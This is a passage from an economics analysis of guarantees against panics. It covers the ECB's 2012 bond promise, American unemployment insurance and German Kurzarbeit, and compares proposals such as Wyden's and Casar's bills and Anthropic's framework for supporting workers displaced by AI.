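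The model of Ayres and colleagues gives mixed support to the panic explanation. In the model, a government in Spain's position defaults much more often when lenders are more pessimistic, even if nothing else about the economy changes. But at the level of pessimism they think realistic for Spain, the government cuts its borrowing to avoid high rates, and the 2012 spike in rates does not occur. They suggest that a sudden change in lenders' mood might explain the spike, but they did not model one.

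### Weak banks, slow reform and other criticisms

The promise also enriched banks that held the bonds, because bond prices rose even though the ECB bought none. Acharya, Eisert and colleagues, in *Whatever It Takes* (2019), found that bank equity rose by an average of 8 percent in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and by about 1 percent elsewhere.

Banks that were still weak used their new lending capacity to keep failing customers in business and avoid admitting losses, as American savings and loans had done in the 1980s. About 8 percent of the loans in the study after the announcement went to struggling firms at interest rates below those that the safest companies paid. By 2016 about 15 percent of these firms had defaulted, twice the rate among the others. In industries with an average increase in such firms, employment at healthy competitors grew 5.5 percentage points less than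 it otherwise would have.

Banks with plenty of capital, by contrast, lent more to healthy firms. Acharya, Eisert and colleagues therefore blame the failure to repair or close weak banks alongside the programme, which they think probably prevented a worse downturn. Their results are a reason to pair a guarantee with measures to deal with the losses that the panic has hidden.

Jens Weidmann, then head of Germany's central bank, opposed the programme and warned that governments could become dependent on central-bank money. The ECB replied that a country had to accept reforms before it got any help. But Spain and Italy got lower interest rates without ever signing up to the required programme, so its conditions never applied to them. The promise must have removed some pressure to cut deficits, since fear of high interest rates makes the government in Ayres and colleagues' model borrow less.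 Whether that was a loss depends on the source of the pressure. When panic raises rates, a government pays more because of what lenders believe about one another, and the extra interest leaves it less money for reforms.

Others say that recovery was already under way. Draghi had told the London audience that progress over the previous six months was "extraordinary", and European leaders had agreed in June to supervise banks jointly. However, Spain's yield reached its record after that agreement, and the euro area's output shrank by 0.2 percent in the second quarter of 2012, according to *Text of the speech by ECB President Mario Draghi*. The recession ended only in the spring of 2013. Bergman, Hutchison and Jensen (2019) compared how markets reacted to ECB measures, European rescue programmes and national austerity, and they list the 2012 promise among the measures that calmed bond markets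 at first. The timing is good evidence that the promise caused the initial fall in yields, but weaker evidence about its effect in the following years.

### The court case over an unlimited promise

European law forbids the ECB from financing governments. Peter Gauweiler, a member of the German parliament, and thousands of other citizens challenged the programme in Germany's Constitutional Court. In early 2014 the judges said the programme probably exceeded the ECB's powers and asked the European Court of Justice to rule on it.

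In June 2015 the European Court of Justice upheld the programme as monetary policy. It required safeguards so that investors could not buy new bonds knowing for certain that they could resell them to the ECB. For example, the ECB must wait some time after a government sells a bond before buying it, and must not announce its purchases in advance. The court accepted that the programme had no stated limit on purchases, reasoning that announcing one would probably make it less effective.

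The German court accepted the ruling in 2016 but interpreted it more strictly, holding that Germany's central bank could take part only if the volume of purchases was limited from the outset. The ECB could therefore face a legal dispute if it ever used the programme. Yields stayed far below their 2012 peaks during the case, so investors either expected the ECB to win or did not think it would need to buy bonds.

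### What made the promise believable

The ECB could pay in euros it created itself, so it did not need to collect taxes or find lenders during a crisis. The lack of a ceiling mattered because, under a limited promise, every investor would still have had a reason to sell before the money ran out, just as depositors have a reason to withdraw early when a guarantee can cover only some of them.

The conditions a country had to meet limited what the ECB might lose. In the example of the government that owes 100, a promise to buy its bonds at 3 percent costs nothing, because the government can always pay 103. If it owed 110, it would default in a bad year even at that rate, and an ECB that held all the bonds would lose about 4 a year on average. Reforms that reduce debt keep it low enough for the promise to cost nothing. The conditions also made it easier for countries such as Germany to accept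 the programme.

But conditions give investors something new to doubt. The ECB said it would stop buying if a country broke the terms, but stopping would restart the panic. The threat is therefore about as believable as a government's threat to abandon the uninsured depositors of a large bank. Investors may also doubt that a government would agree to the terms in time. In July 2022 the ECB created a similar tool, the Transmission Protection Instrument, for countries that already follow sound policies. The ECB has used neither tool. Aurore Lalucq, who chairs the European Parliament's economic committee, told Lagarde that the rules for activating the newer one "remain vague" and that the ambiguity could weaken the ECB's tools.

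### Creating euros does not create goods

A central bank can always pay the euros owed on a bond, but it cannot guarantee how much they will buy. Suppose an economy produces 100 baskets of goods and people spend 100 euros on them, so each basket costs 1 euro. If a panic leads people to hoard 20 euros, spending falls to 80 euros and firms cut production. The central bank can create 20 euros to replace the missing spending, and prices need not rise, because the economy can still produce 100 baskets.

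Suppose a war or a failed harvest cuts production to 80 baskets, and the government creates money to keep everyone's income unchanged, at a total of 100 euros. A basket then costs 1.25 euros. The government has kept its promise in full, but each euro buys a fifth less. Newly created money can stop a coordination failure, but if the loss is real, the money only determines who bears the loss.

The ECB promised to withdraw money elsewhere, which can limit inflation but requires it to pay interest. The ECB made a loss in each year from 2023 to 2025, partly because it owed interest on liabilities from bond purchases under its other programmes. Those losses followed the inflation of 2021 to 2023, when annual inflation in the euro area peaked above 10 percent and the ECB raised its interest rates by 4.5 percentage points. Energy costs and disrupted supply caused much of that inflation, but the episode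 shows how quickly a central bank may have to choose between creating money and protecting its value.

One can infer that a country with its own currency could always pay a stated sum to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Whether that sum would still cover their rent and food depends on what the economy produces when they claim it. If AI keeps output high while jobs disappear, there will be goods to buy, and creating money to pay workers is less likely to raise prices. Housing, and care that only people can give, could still become more expensive because AI would add little to their supply.

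## Unemployment benefits as a standing guarantee

Most rich countries have had unemployment insurance for decades, whereas the ECB made its promise to bondholders in the middle of a crisis. The insurance pays people who lose a job part of their old wage for a limited time, on terms set by law before the layoffs happen. It is the closest thing to an advance guarantee that most households have, and employed people seem to save less where it is more generous. But in the United States the benefits guaranteed in advance are limited, and Congress has usually made them generous only after a recession had begun.

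### What the law promises beforehand

A benefit's *replacement rate* is the share of previous pay that it covers. Regular American benefits replace roughly half of a typical worker's pay, up to a weekly maximum that each state sets, and in most states they last up to 26 weeks.

Since 1970, the Extended Benefits program has added weeks of benefits when unemployment is high. It uses a *trigger*, a measured condition that starts payments without a new political decision. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the rules back to 1976. Every state must add 13 weeks when its insured unemployment rate, the share of insured workers who are claiming benefits, averages at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and is at least 120 percent of its average one and two years earlier. States can also adopt easier rules, including one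 that adds 13 weeks when the ordinary unemployment rate reaches 6.5 percent and is at least 10 percent higher than it was one or two years earlier.

The comparison with earlier years suits a short recession better than a slow decline. Suppose AI pushes a state's insured rate from 4.5 to 5 and then to 5.5 percent over two years. The last rate is only 16 percent above the average of the first two, so the state does not meet the mandatory trigger. If the rate instead jumps to 8 percent and stays there, the extra weeks of benefits stop after two years because 8 percent is no longer an increase over the earlier years.

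Anything beyond these rules needs a new law. Congress has passed a temporary extension in every recession since 1958. During and after the Great Recession, workers in some states could claim benefits for up to 99 weeks, but that took 12 separate acts (Kekre 2021, *Unemployment Insurance in Macroeconomic Stabilization*). A worker who feared losing their job in 2007 could not have relied on these extensions because Congress had not yet passed them.

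Germany also insures jobs that still exist. Under its short-time work scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, a firm with too few orders cuts its employees' hours, and the state pays 60 percent of the take-home pay they lose, or 67 percent if they have children. Suppose a firm with ten workers loses a fifth of its orders. If it dismisses two, each of them loses 40 percent of their take-home pay, since ordinary unemployment benefit also pays 60 percent. The other eight wonder who will be next. If all ten work four days a week instead, each loses 8 percent. The state pays the same either way, but nobody faces the large loss that gives households a reason to hoard. About 1.5 million workers were on the scheme at its 2009 peak, and about 6 million in April 2020.

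| Scheme | What starts the payments | In law before a crisis? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular American benefits | A worker loses a job and claims | Yes |
| Extended Benefits | A state's unemployment passes the trigger | Yes |
| Temporary American extensions and supplements | Congress passes a law | No |
| Kurzarbeit | An employer shows that a fall in work is temporary | Yes, and the government can lengthen it by decree |

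The promise of unemployment benefits can calm only the people it covers. American benefits normally exclude the self-employed, who numbered about 16.5 million in 2025, and most people looking for a first job, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. The think tank adds that the program was not designed for a large structural change such as AI might bring.

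### Saving less because the benefit exists

To stop a panic, a promise has to change what people do while they still have jobs. Engen and Gruber (2001), in *Unemployment Insurance and Precautionary Saving*, tested whether unemployment insurance does this. American states pay different benefits, so two people with the same wage can expect different amounts if they lose their jobs. Engen and Gruber calculated the replacement rate workers could expect and compared it with their households' financial assets. Households held 1.4 to 5.6 percent less in financial assets where the rate was 10 percentage points higher. In the published version, they estimate that halving the rate would increase the average worker's assets by 14 percent, or $241.

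The effect was stronger for workers at higher risk of unemployment and weaker for older ones, as the theory of precautionary saving predicts. That makes it harder to attribute the result to other differences between states. *Precautionary Saving and Social Insurance*, by Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes, argues that some public programs discourage poorer households from saving at all because they refuse people who have savings. Unemployment insurance has no such test, so this cannot explain what Engen and Gruber found.

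But the effect is small. For someone earning $500 a week, $241 is about half a week's pay, and a household has to save it only once. Engen and Gruber measured the effect of ordinary differences between states, and a new guarantee made during a panic might matter more.

Unemployment benefits reduce the drop in people's consumption after they lose a job. *The Consumption Smoothing Benefits of Unemployment Insurance* (Gruber, 1994) found that consumption fell by an average of 7 percent after a job loss, and estimated that it would have fallen more than three times as far without benefits. Benefits helped less when people had expected the layoff, perhaps because they had already prepared for it. They had no lasting effect on consumption, which matters if AI permanently lowers what a worker can earn.

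Sending cash to everyone in a downturn is an alternative, but workers who fear a layoff may save the money. Iao (2024), in *Why does Unemployment Risk Reduce the MPC over the Business Cycle?*, used survey answers and the 2008 American tax rebate to show that people at higher risk of unemployment spend less of any extra money. A guarantee that pays only after a layoff addresses the fear of losing income, though Iao did not test one.

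A standing guarantee also leaves people more exposed if it fails, because they have saved less. *The role of automatic stabilizers in the U.S. business cycle* (McKay and Reis, 2015) models an 80 percent cut in unemployment and poverty benefits. In the model, households save more after the cut. The variance of output rises by 6 percent, but total consumption becomes slightly steadier because people can draw on their savings.

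### How much benefits steady the economy

Benefits can support demand by moving money to people who spend more of it and by giving everyone else less reason to save. In Kekre's model of the American economy, a household with a job spends 16 cents of an unexpected extra dollar within three months, while one that has been out of work for more than six months spends 59 cents. Whether this raises output depends on prices and the central bank. Kekre simulated three extra months of benefits, available for one year and paid for by taxes.

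| Prices and interest rates | Change in output per extra dollar of benefits |
|---|---|
| Prices adjust freely | −0.50 |
| Prices adjust slowly and the central bank follows its usual rule | +0.60 |
| Prices adjust slowly and the central bank holds its rate fixed | +1.10 |

When the central bank holds its rate fixed, extra benefits raise output more the longer the government says they will last, up to the date when rates can move again. People who expect the benefits to last save less now, which sets off the demand spiral in reverse.

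Kekre applies the model to 2008–2014 and finds that unemployment would have been up to 0.4 percentage points higher without the extensions. Trigari and Gorn, in *Assessing the Stabilizing Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions*, use a different model and get a similar figure, 0.35 points. These effects are modest for benefits that lasted almost four times as long as usual, but the extra weeks went to a small group of long-term unemployed people.

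In *Optimal Automatic Stabilizers*, McKay and Reis (2021) study benefits whose level never changes, which are closer to an advance guarantee. They calculate that the best replacement rate for the United States is 35 percent without recessions and 56 percent with them. The difference arises largely because benefits weaken a loop in which fear of unemployment makes people save more, which lowers demand and raises unemployment. When McKay and Reis changed the model so that the central bank offset this fear, benefits lost about four-fifths of their power to steady hiring. Benefits also did little if prices adjusted freely or the central bank fought inflation very hard.

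The large role of fear in that model conflicts with the small role that Consolo and Hänsel found. All these models describe benefits that the government actually pays to people who are out of work. None of them covers the possibility that a promise of benefits could prevent a slump and so cost nothing.

### The 600-dollar supplement

In late March 2020, as the pandemic closed much of the American economy, Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit until the end of July. Someone who had earned $600 a week and qualified for $300 in benefits now got $900. Most unemployed people received more than their old jobs had paid. *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022) traced the effects in Chase customers' bank accounts.

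Congress could not agree on what should follow, so the supplement dropped to zero at the start of August. President Trump ordered six weeks of smaller payments, most of which arrived after that program had expired. A $300 supplement began in January 2021, and Congress later extended it to September. Several states stopped paying it in June because they thought it was keeping people from work. The supplements cost nearly half a trillion dollars in all.

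People usually cut back when they lose a job, but while the $600 supplement lasted, unemployed households spent more than they had before the pandemic. Their spending fell when the supplement ended and rose again when the $300 supplement began. Within a month, their spending rose or fell by 27 to 42 cents for each dollar of benefits gained or lost. Ganong and colleagues estimate that the supplements account for more than a fifth of the recovery in total spending.

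It is much harder to tell whether the promise calmed people who still had jobs. Employed households cut their spending sharply, and Americans saved about a third of their after-tax income in April 2020. This is poor evidence that they feared layoffs, because restaurants and shops had closed, people were afraid of infection and the government was sending out checks. Ganong and colleagues also used employed households as their main comparison group, so that comparison could not show whether the end of the supplement frightened those households into spending less.

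Households also behaved as if each change had surprised them, even when the law had set the date. They did not cut their spending in July to prepare for August. This is a problem for the theory of guarantees, because a promise of future money can reassure only people who think ahead. Engen and Gruber's results suggest that workers do take account of long-standing rules, so a familiar promise may work better than a new one. People who do not look ahead may also be slow to panic about future job losses from AI.

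### Payments that came late or went to thieves

State unemployment offices could not keep up with claims in spring 2020. Some people whose pay stopped at the end of March received their first benefit in early April, while others waited until the end of May or later. Those who waited eventually got back payments, but their card and cash spending jumped only in the week the money arrived. In the month after benefits began, households with little in the bank two years earlier spent 53 cents of each dollar of benefits, while those with more spent 29 cents.

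A worker who remembers the delays in unemployment benefits in 2020 has a reason to build up savings even though the law guarantees those benefits, much like the insured depositors in Gujarat who feared a long wait for their money. Delay matters most to people without savings. In a 2025 Federal Reserve survey that Equitable Growth quotes, 37 percent of respondents could not have covered a $400 purchase with cash or its equivalent.

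The guarantee was also stronger in some states than in others. Congress had temporarily extended benefits to the self-employed and gig workers, but Equitable Growth reports that in 2020 about 90 percent of unemployed workers in California received benefits, compared with only 25 percent in Florida, where benefits also last for fewer weeks.

Paying quickly made fraud easier. Criminals filed claims in other people's names, helped by the program for the self-employed, which at first accepted applicants' own word about their lost work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2023 that between $100 billion and $135 billion was lost to fraud, or 11 to 15 percent of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. The checks states added to stop fraud delayed honest claims. California stopped accepting new applications for two weeks in September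 2020 while it installed a system for verifying identity. Fraud therefore damages the guarantee's credibility, because the checks slow payments to people who need them and the losses give taxpayers a reason to oppose the next program.

### Whether benefits keep people out of work

The best-studied drawback of unemployment insurance is worker moral hazard, meaning that someone with a good benefit may search less hard for work or turn down a poor job. In a hypothetical example, a typical person draws $500 a week for 15 weeks, or $7,500, and the government raises the benefit by 10 percent.

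| How much longer people claim for each 1 percent rise in benefits | Length of claim | Extra cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| No longer | 15 weeks | $750 |
| 0.1 percent | 15.15 weeks | about $830 |
| 0.5 percent | 15.75 weeks | about $1,160 |

McKay and Reis assume a response of 0.5 percent, but Ganong and colleagues found only 0.06 to 0.22 percent during the pandemic. The share of recipients who found a new job each week fell by 4 percentage points when the pandemic began, and rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the $600 supplement ended. Ganong and colleagues estimate that the supplements caused only 5 percent of the shortfall in employment. About half of the gap between this small effect and earlier estimates arises because the supplements were temporary and came when few people were finding work anyway. The other half reflects conditions specific to the pandemic, such as employers recalling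 former staff, so it may not apply elsewhere.

Economists have argued longest over the benefit extensions during the Great Recession. Marcus Hagedorn and co-authors (2019) compared neighboring counties across state borders, where economies are similar but benefits differ, and found that longer benefits raised unemployment substantially. They argue that workers with longer benefits can hold out for higher pay, so employers advertise fewer jobs.

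Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis (2019) instead used errors in the unemployment data. A state's benefit extension depends on the first estimate of its unemployment rate, which statisticians later revise, so some states got extra weeks of benefits that the corrected figures did not justify. The researchers compared these states with others that had the same true unemployment to isolate the effect of the benefits. They estimated that the extensions raised unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points.

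Acosta and colleagues point out weaknesses in both designs. People commute across state borders, which blurs comparisons between counties, and other researchers found that Hagedorn's results depended on the data and period used. The mistakes that Chodorow-Reich and colleagues used did not last long, and the revisions partly reflect what happened to unemployment later, which could hide some of the effect.

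Their own study compares states that met the same unemployment conditions but had adopted different optional triggers. Adding 13 weeks of benefits raised unemployment by 0.28 percentage points where people could already claim for less than 60 weeks, and by about zero where they could claim for longer. Few people stay out of work long enough to use an eightieth week, so adding it changes little. The small estimates from the Great Recession are therefore a poor guide to the effect of adding weeks to the ordinary 26.

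These comparisons between states also leave out the central bank, which sets one interest rate for the whole country. That is one reason Kekre can find that benefit extensions lowered national unemployment when interest rates were stuck near zero.

Benefits may do less harm to employment when jobs are scarce. Suppose a hundred people are looking for work and there are 30 vacancies. If 20 people stop looking, the other 80 can still fill every vacancy, and total employment does not change. If there were 100 vacancies instead, 20 would stay empty. The example holds the number of vacancies fixed, but if Hagedorn is right, more generous benefits would reduce the number of vacancies.

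By inference, moral hazard would do little harm if AI left fewer jobs than people who wanted them. It could do more harm if AI removed office jobs while care homes and building firms were short of staff, because the benefit might then delay a move workers would eventually have to make.

### Layoffs at the state's expense

In 1976 the economist Martin Feldstein argued that unemployment insurance encourages employers to make temporary layoffs, in which a firm sends workers home during a quiet spell and later calls them back. American employers pay for the insurance through a payroll tax that rises when their former workers claim benefits, but states limit the rate, so a firm often repays only part of what its layoffs cost.

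Suppose a worker would still produce goods worth $200 in a quiet week and could draw $500 in benefits if laid off. If the firm later repays the full $500 in tax, the layoff leaves the two of them $200 worse off. If it repays half, they keep $250 between them, which is more than the $200 they give up, so they gain from the layoff even though the country loses $200 of output. A firm already paying the top tax rate repays nothing for further layoffs.

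Making employers repay in full would remove this subsidy and make them bear some of the damage that their layoffs do to other firms' sales. But a firm with a large bill for past layoffs may be slower to hire, and raising the tax in a recession takes money from firms when they are weakest.

Short-time work creates a similar problem, since an employer can claim for hours it would have cut anyway. German firms normally pay social insurance contributions on the lost hours, which discourages overuse, but the government refunded those contributions during the pandemic. Pierre Cahuc, Francis Kramarz and Sandra Nevoux found that short-time work in France during the Great Recession saved jobs cheaply in firms whose revenue had collapsed, but saved none in firms with milder losses.

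Germany requires the fall in work to be temporary, which limits these costs and would probably exclude most jobs lost to AI. A firm that expects its orders to return next year has a reason to keep its team, and the subsidy helps it wait. If software has permanently taken over the work, the subsidy only postpones the dismissal, and the worker may put off looking for another job.

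## Proposals to guarantee incomes if AI displaces workers

American unemployment insurance already covers most laid-off workers, whether or not AI caused the layoff. Since 2025, economists, politicians and an AI company have proposed guaranteeing more support if AI puts many people out of work. Whether such a guarantee could calm frightened households depends on whom it covers, how much it pays, what triggers it, who is legally bound to pay and where the money comes from. Most of the plans do not specify at least one of these, and none had become law by late 2026.

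### Seven plans side by side

In June, the AI company Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* suggesting what the American government could do as unemployment rises. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who was running for Congress, proposed an "AI Dividend" in April. A memo from his team called it "an insurance policy" (Axios, *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, 2026). AI Frontiers' commentary *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) argues for a new social insurance program. In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu (2025) proposes combining insurance for displaced workers with a small payment to everyone. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) proposes a tax on company shares that would start only in a crisis.

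Two bills in Congress go further than the rest. Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on October 23, 2026. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes it in detail. Rep. Greg Casar announced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026).

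| Plan | Who is paid | How much | What starts it | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at high unemployment | Unemployed people, including some who get nothing now | Not stated | About 10 percent unemployment | Government borrowing at first |
| Bores | Americans generally | Not stated | Sustained falls in work or wages, or output growing without jobs | Tax on AI use, stakes in AI companies, changes to business tax |
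| AI displacement insurance | Employees and contractors who lose work to AI | Depends on past pay, prospects and retraining | Losing a job to AI | Contributions, higher for firms that use more AI |
| Marinescu | Workers displaced by AI, plus a small payment to all | Longer unemployment benefits and part of any pay cut | Losing a job to AI; the payment to all can grow if jobs stay scarce | For the payment to all, a tax on the digital sector |
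| Mills | All adults, or only those in need | $13,630 a year by 2050 in an extreme case | An index of job disruption above 37 for six months | Tax on company shares |
| Wyden's bill | Unemployed people, including gig workers | Up to 52 weeks of benefits | 8.5 percent unemployment | Taxes on data centers, in a separate proposal |
| Casar's bill | People hired into new jobs programs | Wages | A tax whose rate rises with unemployment | The same tax, on large AI companies |

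### Promises and lists of options

A promise calms people only if they can work out what they would get. Wyden's bill comes closest to an advance guarantee because it specifies a length of benefits and an unemployment rate, and workers could claim by right if Congress passed it. It would also create an allowance for jobseekers the present system doesn't cover and pay up to 26 extra weeks of benefits to people who retrain after technology displaces them. An earlier Wyden bill, U.S. Congress' *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), would have made the federal government pay the full cost of extended benefits. Federal funding would make the promise more credible, because states have to keep their operating budgets close to balance and cannot borrow freely in a slump.

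Blake reports that the new bill is unlikely to get through a committee that Republicans controlled in October. It will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

Casar's bill would pay for jobs in childcare, eldercare, housing and other fields, but a worker who lost a job to AI would still have to be hired for one. It would tax AI companies 2 percent of the value of the tokens they process (the small units of text that AI models read and write) or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services, whichever raises more. The rates would be higher when unemployment is above 5 percent. The Treasury could suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, and mass unemployment might well count as one.

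Most other bills promise workers less. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would set up a fund, paid for by the industry, for training and a stronger safety net. Kumaresan (2026) reports in *AI Tax Coming?* that Senator Brian Schatz has drafted a bill to start "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment stays above 5.5 percent for two quarters. Households could not rely on that response without knowing what it would include.

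The bipartisan bills would require the least money. One would track layoffs in which AI played a large part, and another would give firms a tax credit of up to $2,500 per employee for AI training (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). A third would set up a commission to study the problem (Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Rep. Jacobs, Rep. Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers*, 2026).

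Anthropic's framework lists policy options by unemployment rate. At around 5 percent, Anthropic recommends training grants, investment accounts for all Americans and tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles instead of dismissing them. At around 10 percent, it recommends longer unemployment benefits and monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out. It would also support rules that slow layoffs, provided that they bind every firm. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, Anthropic would consider extending benefits further, and it mentions basic income, public investment funds and shares in AI companies. But it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case.

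As benefits last longer, Anthropic would also move them toward a common floor, because paying people according to their old wages for years is hard to justify on grounds of fairness or cost. If the floor were $400 a week, someone who had earned $600 would keep two-thirds of their wage, while someone who had earned $1,600 would keep a quarter. The higher earner would still have good reason to hoard cash, and AI threatens many well-paid office jobs.

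Anthropic writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends. It has so far committed $350 million to research and a fellowship program.

### Money that arrives when people need it

Ireland's guarantee got into trouble partly because the crash that ruined its banks also sharply reduced its tax revenue. Bores and Mills both try to avoid this problem by drawing on wealth that should grow if AI replaces workers.

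In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores proposes that the government hold warrants in AI companies, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose a company's shares cost $100 today and the government may buy a million of them at $300. If the company replaces workers on a huge scale and its shares reach $1,000, the government gains $700 million. If the shares never pass $300, the government gains nothing, but income payments would probably not be needed either.

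Mills's tax depends on an index with three parts:

- the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 without a job
- the percentage of the workforce who want more hours than they can get, or who have recently stopped looking for work
- twice the number of percentage points by which wage growth lags behind inflation, scaled by the share of people in work

Mills considers 22 the healthy level for the index. The tax would start once the index had stayed above 37 for six months. Companies would then pay 0.01 percent of their value each quarter for every point the index was above 22, up to 0.49 percent.

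The payments would start small. In Mills's example, the tax begins in 2032 at 0.176 percent a quarter, when the total value of all companies is $96 trillion. That raises about $676 billion a year, and the 60 percent that goes to the public comes to about $1,500 a year for each of some 270 million adults. Mills's figure of $13,630 applies to 2050, in a scenario where 70 percent of working-age adults have no job.

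Both schemes raise the most money when AI has made companies rich. In a demand spiral that started from fear alone, sales and share prices would fall together, as they did from 2007 to 2009, when American share prices fell by more than half. The warrants would then be worthless and Mills's tax would raise less. This suggests that either scheme could help compensate workers for a fundamental loss, but that a government would also need to be able to borrow to back a promise meant to stop a panic.

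Claims on AI displacement insurance would rise in a recession while contributions shrank, as the AI Frontiers commentary acknowledges. The fund would need government backing, which the state deposit insurance funds of the 1920s also needed. The commentary also suggests that former claimants who earn more than $400,000 within five years should repay part of their benefits, but few claimants would earn that much.

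Mills took the idea of taxing shares from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who proposed it in 2021 along with a tax on land. Osmonbekov reports that Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders in June 2026 to discuss a public stake in OpenAI and agreed that the public should have one. Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans shares in them. Such shares would spread the gains from AI, but their value would depend on how well the companies did, and workers who lost their jobs would receive no more than anyone else.

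### The case for ordinary unemployment insurance

In The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, the economist Martha Gimbel argues that the United States should repair its existing system, since unemployment insurance already exists in all 50 states and nobody knows which workers AI will displace. A decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists, but radiologists are now in greater demand than ever, so a program for displaced radiologists would have helped the wrong people.

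Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, agree that expanding unemployment insurance would be easier than building something new, and that it pays whatever the cause of a layoff. But they note that six months may be too short for someone who has to learn another occupation, that the cap on benefits means well-paid workers lose far more than half of their income, and that the money stops when a person takes a worse job.

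Wage insurance fills the last of these gaps. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lost jobs to foreign trade, workers aged 50 and over could get half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $1,000 a week to $600 would have received an extra $200 a week. Dynan and colleagues cite research in which eligible workers were more likely to find jobs and earned about as much in the long run as similar workers who were not eligible. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance pays for itself through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, but also less encouraging results from Canada and Germany.

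Marinescu modeled the insurance half of her plan on this trade program, according to Empiricrafting's *Ioana Marinescu on Insuring Workers*. The program's history shows that legal promises can lapse. Congress let its authorization expire, and workers who lost their jobs after June 30, 2022 cannot claim benefits.

One reader objected to Gimbel that unemployment insurance gives nothing to a student who never found a first job. If AI left no jobs to apply for, the government would have to drop the time limit on benefits, then the job-search requirement, then the past-earnings requirement, and would end up with a basic income. The objection is fair if unemployment insurance is meant to address permanent mass joblessness, but weaker if it is meant to counter a panic, because people who fear a layoff have jobs and mostly qualify.

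### Robin Hanson's private insurance

The economist Robin Hanson thinks workers could insure themselves without waiting for the government. On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes defining an extreme event, such as the share of adults in the labor force falling from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in under ten years. A fund would split a mix of shares, bonds and property into two assets. Holders of one asset would receive the whole mix if the event happened by a set date, and holders of the other would receive it if not.

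Suppose the mix costs $100 and investors think the event has a 2 percent chance. The first asset would sell for about $2 and the second for about $98. A worker could pay $2 for the first, which would be worth roughly $100 if automation took most jobs. Investors would buy the second because it costs $2 less than the mix and will probably be worth the same. The price of the first would also show everyone how likely investors think the event is.

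This insurance avoids the problem of fiscal capacity because the fund already holds the assets it would pay out. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1 percent yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, but that covers only one year's pay. Replacing 20 years of pay could cost up to 20 times as much. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured workers would still suffer if mass unemployment wrecked society. Hanson replied that more insurance would reduce the damage.

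Hanson's event is also far worse than what could start a demand spiral. At 25 percent unemployment, the labor force could still include most adults, so the asset would pay nothing. Hanson admits he has never persuaded anyone worried about AI to set up the scheme. When workers decide how much insurance to buy, they also have little reason to consider the benefit to other people's jobs, which is an argument for a public scheme even if private insurance were easy to get.

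### Triggers that start too late or not at all

With an automatic trigger, workers don't have to guess what Congress will do. Dynan and colleagues suggest, for example, that Congress could pass a law now that would start a program like Trade Adjustment Assistance if unemployment stayed above a set level.

One advantage of tying a guarantee to national unemployment is that it could prevent a panic without paying out for small job losses. In the example of the hundred households, if the government promised to pay only when at least ten lost their jobs, it would owe nothing when AI took a few. Everyone would still be protected in the slump where 20 lose their jobs, so nobody would have a reason to start the slump.

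The drawback of these triggers is that they delay payments. Wyden's extra weeks would begin when unemployment reached 8.5 percent, which would mean more than 7 million more people out of work than at the November 2026 rate of 4.0 percent. Those laid off first could use up their ordinary benefits before then. Schatz's draft has a lower threshold but requires two full quarters above it, so payments could not begin until at least six months after unemployment jumped. Anthropic says the triggers for the existing Extended Benefits program can also act late and unevenly.

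An unemployment trigger also misses people who stop looking for work. In the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues study, AI raises the unemployment rate by 2 points over 30 years, and the share of adults who are working or looking for work falls by 4 points. Starting from 4.0 percent, unemployment would reach only 6 percent.

| Trigger | In the Great Recession, when unemployment peaked at 10 percent | In the 30-year scenario |
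|---|---|---|
| 5.5 percent unemployment for two quarters (Schatz) | Starts | Starts |
| 8.5 percent unemployment (Wyden) | Starts | Never starts |
| About 10 percent unemployment (Anthropic) | Just starts | Never starts |
| Index above 37 for six months (Mills) | Does not start, as the index peaks at about 35 | Never starts, as the index reaches about 29 |

The figure of 29 assumes that people aged 25 to 54 lose work at the same rate as everyone else and that wages keep pace with prices. Mills set the threshold high on purpose, so that ordinary recessions would not trigger the tax. As a result, 30 percent of people aged 25 to 54 could be jobless, against 20 percent in a normal year, without triggering it. If another 6 percent of the workforce wanted more hours and wages rose as fast as prices, the index would be 36.

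A low threshold has the opposite problem. Schatz's trigger would have been met in the 2008 recession, which had nothing to do with AI. That would be welcome if the response were ordinary unemployment benefits, which people need in any recession. It would make less sense to start a permanent basic income or retrain workers whose old jobs were about to come back. Anthropic also distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in demand for labor, but at first the unemployment rate looks the same in both.

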